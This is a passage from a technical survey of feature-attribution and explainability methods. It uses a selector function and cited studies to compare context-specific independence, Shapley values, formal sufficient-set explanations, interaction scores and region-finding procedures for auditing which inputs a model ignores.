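For a network, Y is the output f(x), so the condition becomes f(x) = f(x′). This is the exact claim, applied to a set of inputs instead of a single one. Hwang and colleagues prove that context-specific and partial independence are special cases of CSSI. They also prove that if CSSI holds in R, it holds in any smaller region within R, and that it still holds when inputs are added to A.

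Their main example has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, both uniform on [0, 1]. The outcome is X₁ plus noise if X₁X₂ < 1/2, and X₂ plus noise otherwise. A network that learned this perfectly would compute

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ if x₁x₂ < 1/2, and x₂ otherwise.

The output follows x₁ wherever x₁ is below 1/2, since the product can't reach 1/2 there. For larger x₁, it follows x₁ as long as x₂ is below 1/(2x₁). If the inputs are independent, the share of the square in which x₂ is irrelevant is

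1/2 + ∫ 1/(2x₁) dx₁ (from 1/2 to 1) = 1/2 + (ln 2)/2 ≈ 0.85.

Contexts describe only some of the cases in which a network ignores an input. If x₁ = 0.3, the output is 0.3 for every x₂, so x₂ is irrelevant in that context. The same is true for any x₁ below 1/2. If x₁ = 0.8, the output is 0.8 until x₂ reaches 0.625, and equals x₂ from there on. So x₂ is relevant in the context x₁ = 0.8, even though it has no effect over most of its range.

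In the rest of the square, x₁ is irrelevant, but no context captures this, because some low values of x₁ change the output whatever value x₂ has. If x₂ = 0.9, for example, the output equals x₁ until x₁ reaches about 0.56 and stays at 0.9 after that.

| Region | Irrelevant input | Share of the square | Share that contexts cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁x₂ < 1/2 | x₂ | 85% | 50% |
| x₁x₂ ≥ 1/2 | x₁ | 15% | 0% |

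Partial independence does better because it can express that the output is the same for all x₁ between 0.56 and 1 when x₂ = 0.9. But it needs a separate statement for every value of x₂, while a single CSSI statement describes the whole region.

### Irrelevant inputs that help to decide the region

At the point (0.8, 0.6) the output is 0.8, and small changes to x₂ have no effect. Raising x₂ to 0.7 moves the point across the boundary, and the output drops to 0.7. So x₂ is irrelevant within the region but helps determine whether a case is in it. Hwang and colleagues note that this differs from context-specific independence, where the context excludes the irrelevant inputs. In the selector function, for example, changing b cannot affect whether s = 1.

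An audit that says a model ignores an input in a region could mislead readers if the region's definition uses that input. Suppose a lending model ignores postcode whenever a formula combining income and postcode exceeds some threshold. An applicant above the threshold could still lose the loan by moving house, if the new postcode takes them below it. To rule this out, the auditor has to define the region without using postcode, as in "applicants with a credit history".

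How much x₂ matters overall is separate from the size of the region. If an auditor draws a point from the whole square and replaces x₂ with a new value drawn uniformly, the output changes in exactly a quarter of cases, namely those where x₁ is above 1/2 and either the old or the new value of x₂ is above the boundary. An auditor who accepted exceptions in 25 per cent of cases would conclude that the network ignores x₂ everywhere.

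### When the set of relevant inputs is unique

Hwang and colleagues call A a local parent set of R if A satisfies the CSSI condition and no proper subset of A does. If R has only one local parent set, we can call its members "the inputs that matter in R", but R may have more than one such set.

A simplified version of one of their examples has two inputs between 0 and 1. The output is 0 when both are below 1/2 and 1 when both are at least 1/2. These two cases correspond to two squares, which together form the region R. Within R, either input alone determines the output, so each is irrelevant given the other. They are not both irrelevant, because the output still varies within R.

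Their uniqueness theorem states that a convex region has exactly one local parent set. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose that x₁ alone and x₂ alone were each enough to determine the output in a convex region. Between any two points in the region, we could follow the line in tiny steps that each change only one input. No step could change the output, because each leaves x₁ or x₂ fixed, and either is enough to determine it. The output would therefore be the same at both points, so neither input would be needed. This argument fails for the two squares, because changing one input by enough to leave the first square also takes the point outside R.

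Convexity is sufficient but not necessary. The region where x₁x₂ < 1/2 in the earlier example isn't convex, because it contains (0.49, 1) and (1, 0.49) but not the point halfway between them. Hwang and colleagues note that it still has only one local parent set, {x₁}. A box, in which each input has its own interval, is always convex, so it avoids the problem.

The theorem also assumes that the inputs have a strictly positive density, so no combination of values is impossible. Gaps in the data can break up a convex region. Peters (2014), in *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence*, constructs a case where A lies between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2, and B equals A plus noise of at most 0.3 in either direction. The outcome is about 10 when B is above 0.5 and about 0 when B is below −0.5. A and B always have the same sign, so they predict the outcome equally well.

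The intersection property fails here. Under this property, if X is independent of A given B, and independent of B given A, then X is independent of A and B together. Peters proves that, for continuous densities, the property holds when the possible combinations of A and B form a single connected piece. It also holds for separate pieces if a chain of pieces connects any two, with each piece sharing some value of A or of B with the next. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) notes that the property can fail for discrete variables too.

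Peters knew of no method for determining from such data whether the outcome depends directly on A or on B. If the outcome were a network's output, an auditor could find out by setting A to 1.5 and B to −1.5 and running the network. But that combination never occurs in the data, and researchers disagree about whether the network's response to it is informative.

### Correlated inputs and the choice of replacement

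Janzing and colleagues reduce the problem to two binary inputs that always have the same value, with both values equally likely. The network computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it uses the first input and ignores its copy. Whether a method detects this depends on how it varies the inputs.

As described earlier, independent replacement draws a new value for an input from the data without regard to the other inputs, while conditional replacement takes them into account. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give formulas for an importance measure based on each kind of replacement. Each measure is half the average squared change in output when one input is replaced. The table shows both measures for this network, along with Shapley values at the point (1, 1).

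| Measure | x₁ (used) | x₂ (unused copy) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the mean squared change, independent replacement | 1/4 | 0 |
| Half the mean squared change, conditional replacement | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value, independent replacement | 1/2 | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional replacement | 1/4 | 1/4 |

When x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the network uses only x₁, the conditional methods make opposite errors. Replacing x₁ with a value that is plausible given x₂ leaves it unchanged, which makes x₁ seem to have no effect. The conditional Shapley value gives credit to x₂, which the network doesn't use, because revealing x₂ also reveals x₁ and so changes the expected output.

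Strong correlation causes a milder form of the same problem. Suppose s = 1 in the selector function, so that the output is simply a, and a and b are fair coin flips that agree 95 per cent of the time. Replacing a with an independent flip changes the output half the time, but redrawing a conditional on b changes it only 9.5 per cent of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). An auditor who used conditional replacement and allowed the output to change in up to 10 per cent of cases would wrongly conclude that the network ignores a.

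The main argument against independent replacement is that it produces impossible cases. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contained nothing like these cases, so the network's outputs for them may be arbitrary and have little to do with how it responds to real people. Covert and colleagues argue separately that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way to remove inputs consistently with the standard axioms of probability.

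*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) gives a narrower defence of conditional replacement. It argues that the method is right for finding which inputs carry information about the prediction in naturally occurring data, but not for finding what happens when someone changes an input.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested independent and conditional Shapley values on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from LendingClub. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the independent ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to inputs that the model didn't use but that were correlated with ones it did.

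The second task was to find the genes behind a response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Their model was a lasso, a kind of linear regression that tends to pick a few inputs from each correlated group and drop the rest. This time the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, because it also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. The researchers were using the model only to learn about biology. In the terms used above, the gene task therefore concerns the real-world claim, while the loan task concerns the exact or approximate claim.

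Conditional replacement can also reveal inputs that stand in for a forbidden one. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its independent Shapley value was zero, but its conditional value was nonzero because it is correlated with inputs that the model did use. Similarly, if a lender removes ethnicity from its model but keeps postcode, the claim that the model ignores ethnicity would be exactly true, but its decisions could still differ between ethnic groups. Chen and colleagues point out that a simple check of correlations can also find such stand-ins.

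The case for independent replacement is stronger when the claim is about the network itself. Borgonovo and colleagues object to independent replacement, but they cite a proof that their measure is zero under it only if the model doesn't depend on the input. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) adds that independent replacement can distinguish a model that uses body mass index from one that uses weight, which helps in debugging.

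The problem of impossible cases comes from the choice of region. If two cases differ only in input i and have different outputs, they refute the exact claim for any region that contains both, however the auditor found them. An auditor who doesn't care about retired children can exclude them from R and vary the inputs freely among the remaining cases. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar approach for the Shapley value, which uses independent replacement but considers only plausible combinations.

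Comparing only plausible cases can leave too little to compare. With two identical binary inputs, the only plausible cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1). These differ in both inputs, so no comparison shows the effect of changing just one, and the exact claim that the network ignores an input is vacuously true of each. The auditor then has to either run the network on implausible cases or treat the two inputs as one. Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who reports Shapley values state which version they computed, and anyone who claims that a network ignores an input should likewise state which version of the claim they mean.

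### Sufficient sets and formal relevance

Researchers in formal explanation start from a single prediction and look for inputs that guarantee it. A set S of inputs is sufficient at x if fixing those inputs at their values in x fixes the output, whatever values the others take. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call S an abductive explanation if it is also minimal, meaning that no input can be left out. They call an input relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. The paper criticises Shapley values for giving credit to inputs that are irrelevant in this sense, and its first example is the selector function.

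The output is 1 at both (s, a, b) = (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), but the sufficient sets differ:

| Inputs held fixed | Sufficient at (1, 1, 0)? | Sufficient at (1, 1, 1)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any single input | No | No |
| s and a | Yes | Yes |
| s and b | No | No |
| a and b | No | Yes |

At (1, 1, 0) the only minimal set is {s, a}, so b is irrelevant. At (1, 1, 1), {a, b} is also sufficient, because the output is 1 whether s selects a or b. So b is relevant to this prediction, even though context-specific independence makes it irrelevant whenever s = 1.

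The two verdicts are compatible because they cover different sets of cases. To check that {a, b} is sufficient, we let s vary, which includes cases with s = 0, where b matters. Context-specific independence concerns only cases with s = 1. If we also limit the formal definition to that region, {a} is sufficient at (1, 1, 1) and b is no longer needed.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that every input is either necessary for some prediction, meaning that every sufficient set for that prediction contains it, or redundant for all predictions. The same reasoning applies in any region where each input has its own range of values. If changing input i alone changes the output at some x in the region, then every set that is sufficient at x contains i. If changing i alone never changes the output, then i can be removed from any sufficient set. The network's output is therefore exactly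 independent of i in such a region if and only if i belongs to no minimal sufficient set there.

For neural networks, *Slice and Explain* (2026) gives each input an interval of possible values and requires the predicted class to stay the same. The usual procedure starts with all the inputs fixed and tries to free them one at a time. If a solver finds that the class could then change, the input stays fixed. The result can depend on the order in which the inputs are tried. At (1, 1, 1), trying s first frees it and leaves {a, b}, while trying b first leaves {s, a}. An auditor who ran the procedure only once could report {a, b}, which omits the switch input s.

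These checks require a lot of computation for large networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reduces it by letting the other inputs vary only within a small distance of their present values, so the guarantee covers only that neighbourhood. Freeing inputs one at a time leaves a set of fixed inputs from which no more can be removed, but a different set may be smaller. Finding the smallest set is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, according to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026). This means it is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger.

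A weaker definition requires the prediction to hold only with high probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls S a δ-sufficient reason if the class stays the same with probability at least δ when the other inputs are drawn from a stated distribution. Setting δ = 1 gives the original definition. Computation remains difficult under the weaker definition. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that even approximating the size of the smallest such set is NP-hard, for decision trees as well as neural networks.

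The weaker definition can also leave the switch input s out of an explanation. At (1, 1, 0), fixing only a and drawing s and b as fair coin flips keeps the output at 1 with probability 3/4, so {a} is enough when δ = 0.75. At (1, 1, 1), fixing only b also meets this threshold, although the network's output there is a copy of a.

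## What global and additive scores report when an input matters only in a region

The selector function is small enough that we can calculate the common scores exactly. It outputs a when s = 1 and b when s = 0. Suppose a and b are independent fair coin flips, and s equals 1 with probability p, independently of both.

### Scores averaged over all cases

A simple global importance score is the share of cases in which flipping an input changes the output. Flipping s changes the output whenever a and b differ, which is half the time. Flipping a changes it only when s = 1, which has probability p, so a scores p and b scores 1 − p.

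Permutation importance redraws an input at random instead of flipping it. If the correct answers are the selector's own outputs, accuracy starts at 100 per cent, and an input's score is the share of cases in which the redraw changes the output. Redrawing a fair coin changes its value half the time, so the score is p/2 for a and (1 − p)/2 for b. Redrawing s changes its value with probability 2p(1 − p), and half of those changes affect the output, so the score for s is p(1 − p).

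| Input | Flip, p = 1/2 | Permutation, p = 1/2 | Flip, p = 0.01 | Permutation, p = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.495 |

At p = 1/2 the scores don't distinguish the three inputs from each other, or the selector from a majority vote. A majority vote outputs whichever value at least two of three fair bits have. Flipping any bit changes the output exactly when the other two differ, so all the scores are again 0.5 and 0.25. But in a majority vote, fixing one input never makes another irrelevant.

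At p = 0.01, input a has a flip score of 0.01, although it alone decides the output whenever s = 1. The score is a correct average, but an auditor who dropped every input with a permutation score below 0.02 would drop both a and the switch input s.

Measures of association do even worse with s. The output is 1 half the time at either value of s, so the correlation and the mutual information between s and the output are both zero. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives a similar example, the exclusive-or of two fair bits, where each bit alone is independent of the output but becomes dependent on it once the other bit is known. An analyst who screened inputs by correlation or mutual information before looking for regions could discard the input that defines them.

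### Shapley values for a single case

A local score doesn't average over cases, but a Shapley value still averages over the values that the unrevealed inputs might take. Consider the case (s, a, b) = (1, 1, 0), where the output is 1, and let p = 1/2. The calculation starts with the expected output for each set of revealed inputs:

| Revealed inputs | Expected output | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
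| None | 1/2 | The output is a fair coin flip |
| s = 1 | 1/2 | The output is a, still unknown |
| a = 1 | 3/4 | 1 if s = 1, otherwise a fair flip |
| b = 0 | 1/4 | 0 if s = 0, otherwise a fair flip |
| s = 1, a = 1 | 1 | The output is a |
| s = 1, b = 0 | 1/2 | The output is a, still unknown |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 1/2 | The output depends on s |
| All three | 1 | The output is a |

There are six orders in which to reveal the inputs. In each order, an input's contribution is the change in expected output when its turn comes:

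| Order | s | a | b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s, a, b | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| s, b, a | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| a, s, b | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| a, b, s | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| b, s, a | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| b, a, s | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/4 | 3/8 | −1/8 |

The three values add up to 1/2, the difference between the output of 1 and the average output of 1/2. Once s = 1 is known, b contributes nothing, so its value comes entirely from the three orders that reveal b before s. In those orders, the output might still equal b when b is revealed, so learning that b = 0 lowers the expected output by 1/4. The −1/8 therefore reflects what b does when s = 0, although s = 1 in the case being explained.

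The problem is worse in rare contexts. For general p, the same steps give (1 − p)/2 for s, (1 + p)/4 for a and −(1 − p)/4 for b. At p = 0.01, a scores 0.2525 and b scores −0.2475. The two scores are almost equal in size, even though a decides the output here and b has no effect on it.

An auditor could instead draw the unrevealed inputs only from cases with s = 1. Then a scores 1/2 and b scores 0, as they should, but s scores 0 too because it no longer varies. The auditor would also have to know beforehand to use the context s = 1.

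The switch input can score zero even without this restriction. At (1, 1, 1) with p = 1/2, revealing s after a alone raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, but revealing it after b alone lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. In the other four orders it has no effect. The two changes cancel, so s scores 0, while a scores 3/8 and b scores 1/8. The usual way to turn SHAP values into a global ranking is to average their absolute values. Over all eight cases, this gives 1/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/8 for s, so the switch input ranks last.

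### Irrelevant inputs with large scores

The selector's −1/8 is an example of a pattern that Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva have studied in a series of papers. They compare Shapley values with formal relevance, which is based on minimal sufficient sets. At (1, 1, 0), b is irrelevant in this sense but has a nonzero score, while at (1, 1, 1), s is relevant but has a score of zero.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example in which both failures occur in one prediction. The output is 3 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it is 4 if x₂ = 1 and 0 if x₂ = 0. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 2.5. At the point (1, 1), revealing x₁ first raises the expected output from 2.5 to 3, and revealing x₂ afterwards changes nothing. Revealing x₂ first raises it from 2.5 to 3.5, and revealing x₁ then lowers it to 3. The contributions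 of x₁ are +0.5 and −0.5, so its Shapley value is 0. The contributions of x₂ are 0 and 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5, even though x₂ has no effect on the output in the context x₁ = 1.

In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) went through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary inputs to find out how common such cases are. Each function has 16 points, which makes 1,048,544 predictions.

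| Pattern | Functions with at least one case | Predictions affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant input has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 75% |
| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10% |
| A relevant input has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4% |
| An irrelevant input has the largest score | 1.90% | 0.16% |

The percentages are higher for functions than for predictions because each function has 16 chances to produce a case. The count also weights every possible truth table equally, and most have no pattern anyone would train a model to learn.

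The paper's main example belongs to the rarest group. Its output is 1 when x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and changing x₁ alone leaves it at 0. So x₁ is formally irrelevant to this prediction, yet it has the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each of the others. But x₁ is also a switch input, because no other input matters when x₁ = 1. An auditor looking for regions would therefore want to know about x₁, despite its formal irrelevance at this point.

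Huang and Marques-Silva also examined models published by other researchers. In a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (19.7 per cent). In a textbook tree for judging whether fruit is ripe, this happened in 82 of 486 cases (16.9 per cent). The two researchers then built decision diagrams, which are similar to trees but can merge branches, from five public datasets. The rates ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent. These models are more realistic than random truth tables, but none is a neural network.

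Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that functions with these failures exist for any number of inputs above two or three, depending on the failure. Continuous functions can have them too. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe one with two real inputs where, at the point (1, 1), the only relevant input scores 0 and the irrelevant one scores 1/2. This example is less informative about regions, because the second input is irrelevant throughout its range only when the first equals exactly 1.

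### Replies and repairs

One objection is that Shapley values and formal relevance measure different things, so a disagreement between them isn't an error in either. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that they can't think of any meaning for the scores that would keep these examples from misleading people. Raskutti and colleagues don't take up this dispute, but their framework supports the objection, because they argue that researchers should benchmark two methods against each other only if both target the same notion of irrelevance.

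The selector's −1/8 is the average effect of learning b on the expected output when s may still be unknown. It is a poor guide to whether b could have changed this prediction.

Huang and Marques-Silva make a stronger case when they criticise what advocates have promised. They quote a 2010 paper in which Strumbelj and Kononenko say that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the exact condition: changing the input must never change the output, whatever the values of the other inputs. Even then, if the inputs are dependent, the guarantee holds only for independent replacement. Changing b can change the output when s = 0, so its nonzero score at s = 1 breaks no axiom. The mistake is to apply a guarantee about the whole input space to a single case.

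A more practical defence is that SHAP has proved useful, and Létoffé and colleagues quote recent work that points to its role in discoveries published in leading journals. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and that researchers should reassess the main conclusions of studies that relied on SHAP. The counterexamples don't show how many of those conclusions would change, which depends on how each study used the scores.

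Létoffé and colleagues also propose a repair that keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the expected output with 1 if the revealed inputs are a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1, 0), a set is sufficient only if it contains both s and a, so each scores 1/2 and b scores 0. At (1, 1, 1), {a, b} is also sufficient, so a scores 2/3 and s and b score 1/6 each. The repaired score is zero exactly when an input is formally irrelevant. It still gives b a positive score in a context where b has no effect, because the definition of formal relevance allows s to vary.

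They compared their estimates of these scores with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap between rankings that runs from 0 to 1 and depends mostly on the top few inputs. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, but the average overlap varies more than this suggests. It was 0 for images of handwritten digits, 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers, and about 0.7 for a six-input version of the selector, with two switch inputs and four inputs to choose from. Their tool treats a set of inputs as sufficient if a sample contains no counterexample, so the repaired scores have sampling error too.

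Raskutti and colleagues describe another alternative, MinShap, which scores an input by its smallest contribution over all sets of other inputs instead of the average. It identifies inputs that add nothing once all the others are known, but only if an input that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. The switch input, s, violates this condition. If we measure contributions by the share of the output's variance that the inputs explain, s adds nothing on its own, so its MinShap score is zero, even though it explains another half of the variance once a and b are known.

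### A limit on complete and linear attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without further assumptions about the model, scores such as Shapley values can be no more informative than guessing about whether the model is sensitive to an input near a given case. This result goes further than counterexamples, which leave open the possibility that Shapley values usually indicate such sensitivity correctly.

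The theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of single-input functions, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up an input's partial derivative along a straight line from a baseline point to the case being explained. Conditional Shapley values are not linear in this sense when inputs are correlated, because they can give credit to an input that the model ignores.

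The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must sometimes put it outside the neighbourhood of interest. Second, the set of possible models must include models that combine any behaviour under consideration inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second requirement. Binary inputs such as those of the selector don't meet the first assumption, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

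Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the output is flat near the case or changes there. Let the sensitivity of the user's rule be its worst-case chance of detecting a change, and its specificity the worst-case chance of correctly calling a flat model flat. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already achieves equality.

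The proof builds a model that behaves as required near the case and has whatever score we choose. If a model depends on only one input, completeness and linearity imply that the input's score equals the model's output at the case minus its average output. Changing the model far from the case changes the average, and therefore the score, without changing how the model behaves nearby.

For example, suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, and we want to explain the output at x = 0. In the constant model f(x) = 0, x has a score of 0. It also has a score of 0 in the model f(x) = x, because the output at 0 and the average output are both 0, although this model is sensitive to x everywhere. A third model outputs 0 when x is within 0.2 of zero, then falls in a straight line on each side to −2.5 at x = ±1. Its average output is −1, so x has a score of 0 − (−1) = 1, although the output doesn't change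 near x = 0. The score therefore doesn't show whether the output is sensitive to x near the case being explained.

The theorem concerns the worst case over a large set of models, and training might never produce the models that cause it. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a simple family, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1, for certain baselines, the score differs in sign from the function's slope for between a quarter and a half of the models.

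They also tested trained networks on eight datasets. Five were tables covering wine, credit approval, chess, proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone, and three were standard image collections. They trained ten networks per dataset from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples for each network. To find the right answers, they varied one input by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction and recorded the outputs. For images, they treated each pixel as an input and sampled ten pixels.

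The first task was to determine whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, which a loan applicant might want to know. The second was to determine whether the output was unusually sensitive to an input, meaning that it varied more than in 80 per cent of comparison cases. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. For integrated gradients, the results also depended heavily on the choice of baseline.

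On the tabular data, methods that use only the neighbourhood of the case sometimes did much better. These were the plain gradient; SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly perturbed copies of the case; and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around the case. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are simple enough for the gradient to remain informative some distance from the case. They could not predict which method would work for which task.

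This agrees with another result in the paper, that the gradient can reliably separate sensitive from insensitive models in a small enough neighbourhood. For the two-unit ReLU network that computes the selector, the gradient at (1, 1, 0) is 1 for s, 1 for a and 0 for b, which is correct for all three. But a gradient can miss a switch input. In Amoukou and Brunel's six-input function, the formula changes at X₆ = 0, but the derivative with respect to X₆ is zero everywhere else. Detecting the change requires running the model on both sides of the boundary, and Bilodeau and colleagues recommend evaluating the model repeatedly when no attribution method is known to be reliable.

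### Whether interaction scores recover the context

Giving each input a single score loses information about which inputs work together. Interaction scores add a number for each pair of inputs, or for larger groups, to measure the part of their joint effect that their separate effects don't account for.

The selector has a short exact decomposition of this kind. Let S, A and B be the inputs s, a and b, recoded so that 0 becomes −1 and 1 stays 1. When all eight cases are equally likely,

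f = 1/2 + A/4 + B/4 + SA/4 − SB/4.

Each of the four terms after the constant accounts for a quarter of the output's variance. The input s interacts with both a and b, but a and b do not interact with each other, and s has no separate effect. This pattern distinguishes the selector from a majority vote and suggests that s changes how the other two inputs affect the output.

The strengths alone don't show which input matters in which context, because a reversed selector, which returns b when s = 1 and a when s = 0, has the same strengths. The signed terms do show it, since the two terms containing B in the original selector add up to (1 − S)B/4, which is zero when S = 1, so b has no effect there.

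The decomposition also explains the Shapley value of b at (1, 1, 0). There, b's separate term is −1/4 and its interaction with s is +1/4, so b has no effect overall. An input's Shapley value is its own term plus half of every pairwise term it shares, so b receives −1/4 + 1/8 = −1/8. The other half of the interaction, which would have cancelled this −1/8, goes to s.

An interaction need not mean that either input is ever irrelevant. If the output is a + sa, then s and a interact, but a matters at both values of s. Pairwise scores can also miss a real context. Suppose the output is a when two switch inputs s₁ and s₂ differ, and 0 when they are equal. In the same coding, this function is

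1/4 + A/4 − S₁S₂/4 − S₁S₂A/4.

No pairwise term contains A, so pairwise scores show no interaction between a and either switch input, even though the two switch inputs together determine whether a matters. Only the three-way term shows this dependence. With 20 inputs, there are 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million possible groups.

A complete set of signed interaction terms determines the function and therefore every context in which an input is irrelevant. For binary inputs, however, this set has as many terms as the truth table has rows. For continuous inputs, a strong interaction between X₁ and X₆ also doesn't show that the effect of X₁ changes at X₆ = 0.

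### What a single score per input is still good for

Global scores are useful for finding inputs that a model never uses. If flipping or independently redrawing an input doesn't change the output in any case that can occur, the model doesn't depend on that input in those cases, and there is no need to look for regions where it does. Changes can't cancel out in these scores, because each one counts as positive. A small score still needs checking, as the 0.01 for input a shows, and an estimate can be zero because a limited sample missed a rare context where the input matters.

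A zero from a signed method is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use an input. Raskutti and colleagues show that integrated gradients gives a score of zero to an input the model doesn't use, but can also give zero to one it does use if positive and negative effects cancel. They know of no evidence on how often this happens in applications. The zero for s at (1, 1, 1) comes from the same kind of cancellation, among Shapley contributions.

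Some global scores have the opposite weakness and can be positive for an input that adds nothing to a prediction. Covert and colleagues' version of the Shapley value divides a model's predictive performance among its inputs. According to *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025), it is zero only for an input that is independent of the target and of all the other inputs. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. X₁ is useless for prediction once X₃ is known, but its Shapley value is positive because it helps when X₃ is missing.

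Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) is a better choice for deciding whether to stop collecting an input. It compares the lowest error achievable with and without that input, and is zero exactly when dropping the input does not reduce accuracy within the chosen class of models. The result depends on the class. If X₂ is the square of X₁, it adds no information, but a linear model may still need it to fit a curve.

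LOCO is still an average over all cases. In the selector with p = 0.01, the best model without a is wrong in half of the cases with s = 1 and right in all the others. Because s = 1 in only one case in a hundred, dropping a reduces overall accuracy only from 100 to 99.5 per cent.

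## How regions of differing dependence are found

An auditor who knows the regions can compute a score inside each one, but usually a procedure has to find them first. One family of procedures splits the input space where an input's effect varies most. Another learns which inputs it can ignore in each case. A third converts a model into a circuit or a tree that shows independences explicitly. Some of these procedures examine a trained network and others examine data, so they don't all support the same kind of claim.

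### Splitting where an effect varies

Recursive partitioning divides the input space in two, then divides each part again, and so on. To choose the splits, it needs a measure of how much an input's effect varies. The local effect of input i in a case x is the output minus the average output when input i varies and the other inputs keep their values:

h_i(x) = f(x) − E[f(X_i, x₋ᵢ)],

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the inputs except i. If input i doesn't interact with the others, its local effect depends only on its own value. Heterogeneity measures the departure from this within a region R:

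H_i(R)² = E[(h_i(X) − μ_i(X_i))²],

where μ_i(x_i) is the average local effect over R when input i has the value x_i.

Suppose all eight cases of the selector function are equally likely. When s = 1, the local effect of a is +1/2 if a = 1 and −1/2 if a = 0. When s = 0, it is zero. Averaged over s, the effect is therefore +1/4 for a = 1 and −1/4 for a = 0. Every case differs from its average by 1/4, so H² for a is 1/16. The table gives H² for each input before any split and, averaged over the two halves, after each possible first split.

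| First split | H² for s | H² for a | H² for b | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| On s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On a | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| On b | 1/16 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/8 |

Splitting on s removes all the heterogeneity, so the procedure makes that split and stops. In the half with s = 1, the local effect of b is zero in every case.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) uses this total as one of several criteria for choosing splits, to find regions where different explanation methods agree. One method might average over the other inputs, while another keeps them at their present values. For a single case, the two differ by exactly h_i − μ_i, so removing heterogeneity makes them agree.

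GRANITE takes a trained model and a sample of N cases. For each input, it runs the model on all N² combinations made by pairing that input's value from one case with the remaining inputs from another. It then tries up to 40 thresholds per input, keeps the split that leaves the least disagreement, and repeats this on each side of the split. It stops at a chosen depth or when a region would contain too few cases, then undoes any splits that barely reduced the disagreement. The result is a short list of regions defined by thresholds. Because the criterion above doesn't use correct answers, these regions describe the model.

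Herbinger and colleagues tested this on hourly bicycle rentals, with ten inputs such as the time and the weather. For a small neural network, one split left 26 per cent of the original disagreement on new cases, two levels left 10 per cent, and three left 3 per cent. For boosted trees, the splits were on the hour and on whether it was a working day. Rentals peaked at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days.

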